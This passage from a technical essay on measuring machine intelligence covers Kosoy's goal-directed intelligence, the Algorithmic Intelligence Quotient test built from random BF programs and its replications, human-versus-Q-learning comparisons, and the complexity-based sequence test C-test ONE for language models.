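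Some utility functions have no best agent. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent that first takes a certain action in round t gets utility 1 − 1/t, and an agent that never takes it gets 0. Acting in round 100 is worth 0.99, but acting one round later is always worth more. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of any history determines its utility to any desired precision.

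Another difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing observations, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. With non-negative rewards, the total stops growing, but a utility function may not assign a value to an unfinished history. Suppose utility depends on how long a lamp stays off, with the first round worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If the program stops after one round with the lamp off, the final utility could be anything from 1/2 to 1. One option is to treat the history as finished, as if the agent had died, and assign it a value. Wyeth and Hutter also examine a pessimistic option, which assumes the worst continuation and gives 1/2 here. If the utility function is continuous and a computer can approximate it from below, the pessimistic score can be approximated in the same way. They accept that this mathematical advantage does not justify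 the pessimism.

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to avoid choosing a goal by deriving the reward from the environment. However, the reward still depends on which resource one chooses to economise on, such as program length, running time or energy. A computer can calculate the measure efficiently if the resource is the number of actions, but the measure is generally incomputable if the resource is program length.

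Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure called goal-directed intelligence that looks for the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour. For a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the world, let R be the length of the shortest program for any agent that achieves at least as much expected utility as the agent in question. The agent's score is the highest value, over all utility functions and beliefs, of

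R − K(U) − D

where D measures how far the beliefs depart from the simplicity weighting. If R is 50,000 bits, the utility function takes 2,000 and D is 1,000, the agent scores at least 47,000.

Subtracting K(U) stops an agent from scoring highly on a goal that merely copies its behaviour. Any agent is perfect at the goal of doing exactly what it does. If its behaviour is a patternless list of 10,000 actions, describing that goal and matching the agent each take about 10,000 bits, so the goal gives a score of about 0. A complex goal can still give a high score if achieving it takes many more bits than describing it. An extra 1,000 bits in the goal's description lower the score by 1,000, whereas in Υ an extra 1,000 bits in an environment's description would divide its weight by 2^1000. An agent can also score highly while ignoring its rewards.

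But measuring program length alone gives most ordinary agents low scores. If a computer can calculate the beliefs, a short program can use them to search for the best action, so R is not much larger than the combined complexity of the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy's second version therefore also counts running time and memory. Under it, Deep Blue could score well, because choosing good chess moves takes far more computation than checking who has won.

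Changing the reference machine changes the first version's score by at most a constant number of bits. This is an improvement on Υ, although the constant can still reorder agents whose scores are close. The second version also requires choosing how many bits of program length a given amount of time or memory is worth.

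## Do agents separate when the measure is run as a test?

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but a computer can estimate something close to it by running agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called its score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Agents that learn score well above agents that act at random, so agents do not all tie in practice. The differences among the learning agents are much smaller.

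### Random programs as environments

AIQ avoids calculating K by choosing programs at random, bit by bit. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average of an agent's results already includes the simplicity weighting. If several programs produce the same environment, they all add to its weight, not just the shortest.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, read, write, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added %, which puts a random symbol in the current cell. In each round, the program reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes one symbol for the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and then one for the observation.

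The language does not distinguish the goal from the world. In the programs below, a comma reads an action, which we assume is the latest one, and a full stop writes the contents of the current cell. Each score is the average per round over a long run, taken across a program and a copy of it with all rewards reversed.

| Program | Reward | Observation | Reward-blind agent | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
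| `,..` | Latest action | Latest action | 0 | Close to 100 |
| `,.%.` | Latest action | Random | 0 | Close to 100 |
| `%.,.` | Random | Latest action | 0 | 0 |

The second and third programs contain the same four instructions in a different order, so they are equally likely to come up. The second combines a random world with a simple goal, and a learner does very well. The third combines a predictable world with a random goal, and all agents tie.

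The first bit of every program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so every program has a reversed copy. A reward-blind agent therefore has an expected score of 0, as it does on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, so if all agents tied, they would all score 0.

Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any round, since some of these would never finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. They also discard programs that lack a read or write instruction. A program that never reads cannot respond to the agent's actions, so it gives every agent the same rewards, which cancel out against their reversed versions. Keeping such programs would shrink all scores in the same proportion without changing the ranking. Discarding slow programs could change the ranking, because their rewards may depend on the agent's actions, but raising the limit had no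 measurable effect on the results.

Long programs keep a surprisingly large share of the weight. Suppose each symbol in a program is drawn at random from ten equally likely symbols, one of which ends the program. Each extra symbol makes any particular program ten times less likely, but there are nine times as many programs, so the total probability of each length falls by only a tenth. In a sample of 200,000 accepted programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, while a significant share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of those with 30.

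### How the agents scored

The simplest learner in the test, Freq, tracks the average reward for each action and usually takes the one with the highest average, ignoring its observations. Three others use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning to predict observations and rewards and then simulating possible futures.

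Legg and Veness ran each agent on 10,000 programs, except for MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. With five symbols and 100,000 rounds per program, the random agent scored lowest, then Freq, then the three Q-learners in order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI scored highest, as they had expected. In shorter runs all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model of the world takes a long time to learn.

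*Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) repeated the experiment with new random programs. The best scores of Freq and the Q-learners came within 1.4 points of the originals, with 95% margins of 0.6 or 0.7. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher in runs of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in runs of 100,000, with margins of 1.8. Unknown settings in the original experiment may explain the difference. The order of the agents' best scores did not change.

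The learners' average scores in this replication all lay between about 25 and 60, far above 0, the score they would all have if agents tied. Vadinský also tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the best group of settings averaged 51.9 and the worst 26.8. These differences between versions of one agent were larger than the differences between agents.

Legg and Veness do not report how often a random program produces a goal that depends on what the agent does. Vadinský describes types of program in which the reward does not depend on the agent, such as those that overwrite its action with a random symbol, but does not count them. The scores set a lower limit for the accepted programs. A program whose rewards do not depend on the agent's actions contributes 0 on average, and any other program contributes at most 100, so an average of 51.9 requires rewards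 to depend on the agent's actions in at least about 52% of the accepted programs. The share among all random programs could be lower, since the accepted ones exclude those that never read an action.

Many of these goals seem to be very simple. Freq scores at least 25 without using observations, which suggests that in many environments one action is better than the others. Giving the agents more detailed observations made no significant difference to the average scores. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), the published account of the replication, suggests that the test may not yet be complex enough, because the differences among agents were small.

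Later agents fit the same pattern. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks by reward. All the agents reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed a lot with little training. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) applied the test to a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

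### One language and ten thousand programs

AIQ separates agents in BF, but it would not necessarily do so in every language. On Leike and Hutter's indifference machine, every agent would have an expected score of 0 while the scrambling lasted. Legg and Veness accept that BF is a single data point. They are somewhat reassured that it was the first language they tried, and that the results changed little when they varied the number of symbols or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation.

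Vadinský could not confirm all of this. When the number of possible actions rose from 2 to 20, every learner's score fell except Freq's, and the ranking changed. The agents' settings had been tuned for five symbols, so the change may be due more to the tuning than to the agents. These are all small variations on BF, so they are unlikely to show what effect a very different language would have.

The size of the sample matters most for complex goals. If the family of 1,000-bit codes from the earlier example has the same combined weight in BF, about one in 262,000, a plain random sample of 10,000 programs has only about a 4% chance of including even one member. Missing the whole family hardly affects the estimate, though, because scores run from −100 to 100 and the family can change the gap between two agents by less than 0.001 points. That difference is undetectable with a margin of 0.6, and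 reducing the margin to 0.001 would take 360,000 times as many programs.

Legg and Veness improve on plain random sampling by sorting programs into groups by features such as length, drawing more from the groups where scores vary most, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. When they tested one of the Q-learners, this cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and shifted sampling toward programs of 20 to 40 symbols. The method makes the estimates more precise but leaves the weights unchanged, and a goal as intricate as running a hospital would still never come up.

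### Humans against Q-learning

If AIQ-style tests measure general intelligence, people should score higher than a basic learning algorithm. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same kind of test to a Q-learning agent and to 20 staff and PhD students from a university department. Each test had seven exercises, in which the player moved around a network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards. The player could see both characters but had to work out from the rewards which was which.

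On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, the humans averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the results are still compatible with a small human lead of up to about 0.05.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar exercises and kept the best, while the people took the test without practice. But people could carry lessons from one exercise to the next, and the algorithm started afresh each time. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the test missed the real difference in intelligence between it and people. They suspect the cause is the simplicity weighting, which favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for social skills or for building on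 earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness suggest instead that environments with simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

Humans and Q-learning both did worse as the patterns of Good and Evil became harder to compress. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for humans and −0.44 for Q-learning. We can infer little about complex goals from this, however, because the goal was always to follow Good and avoid Evil. The players could watch the patterns unfold, so most of the complexity was in the environment.

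### Complexity in the tests of 2025 and 2026

*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) proposes a measure that also uses algorithmic complexity and has the same abbreviation as Legg and Veness's test. Its weighting is nearly the opposite, giving more credit for equal performance in a more complex task. Pereyda and Holder object that Legg and Veness's random sampling rarely produces a complex task. In their measure, a task's complexity depends on the size of the smallest agent that can reach each level of performance, which is close to what Legg and Hutter call difficulty. Nobody can calculate this size in general, so they estimate it with a standard type of agent, and they acknowledge that a bad choice of type could make the results very inaccurate.

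Other recent tests use sequences instead of interactive environments. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests leading AI models on sequences of increasing complexity. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), models asked for the pattern behind a SuperARC sequence mostly gave the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence, which does not compress it.

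Hernández-Orallo designed a test, C-test ONE, in which language models continue sequences such as the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A small language model serves as the reference machine. An item's difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest hint found that leads this model to the right answer, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes to reach it. A hint counts as fewer bits if the small model can better predict its wording from the start of the sequence. For example, a 30-bit hint that requires 1,024 tokens gives a difficulty of 40 bits.

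Twelve language models took C-test ONE. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 items passed all the checks, and the models' success rate fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). A model's ability score is the difficulty at which its estimated success rate is one half, so raising that difficulty from 100 bits to 200 doubles the score. Under Υ's weighting, by contrast, an item with 100 more bits of complexity would count 2^100 times less. C-test ONE can therefore separate strong models on hard items that would add almost nothing to Υ.

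The choice of reference machine still affects the results. On items graded by Qwen3-14B, the estimated success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 falls to a third at 105 bits and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94, so Haiku looks stronger. On items graded by Phi-4, another small model, the figures are 97 and 125 bits, so Flash-Lite looks stronger. Only 38 items passed the checks with Phi-4, and not all of them were in the Qwen3-14B set, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

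Every item in C-test ONE has the same goal, to continue the sequence correctly, so the test cannot show how agents cope with complex goals. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending it to small games and grading each game by the complexity of its solution instead of its description. A game with a patternless list of rewards but an obvious best move would then count as easy.
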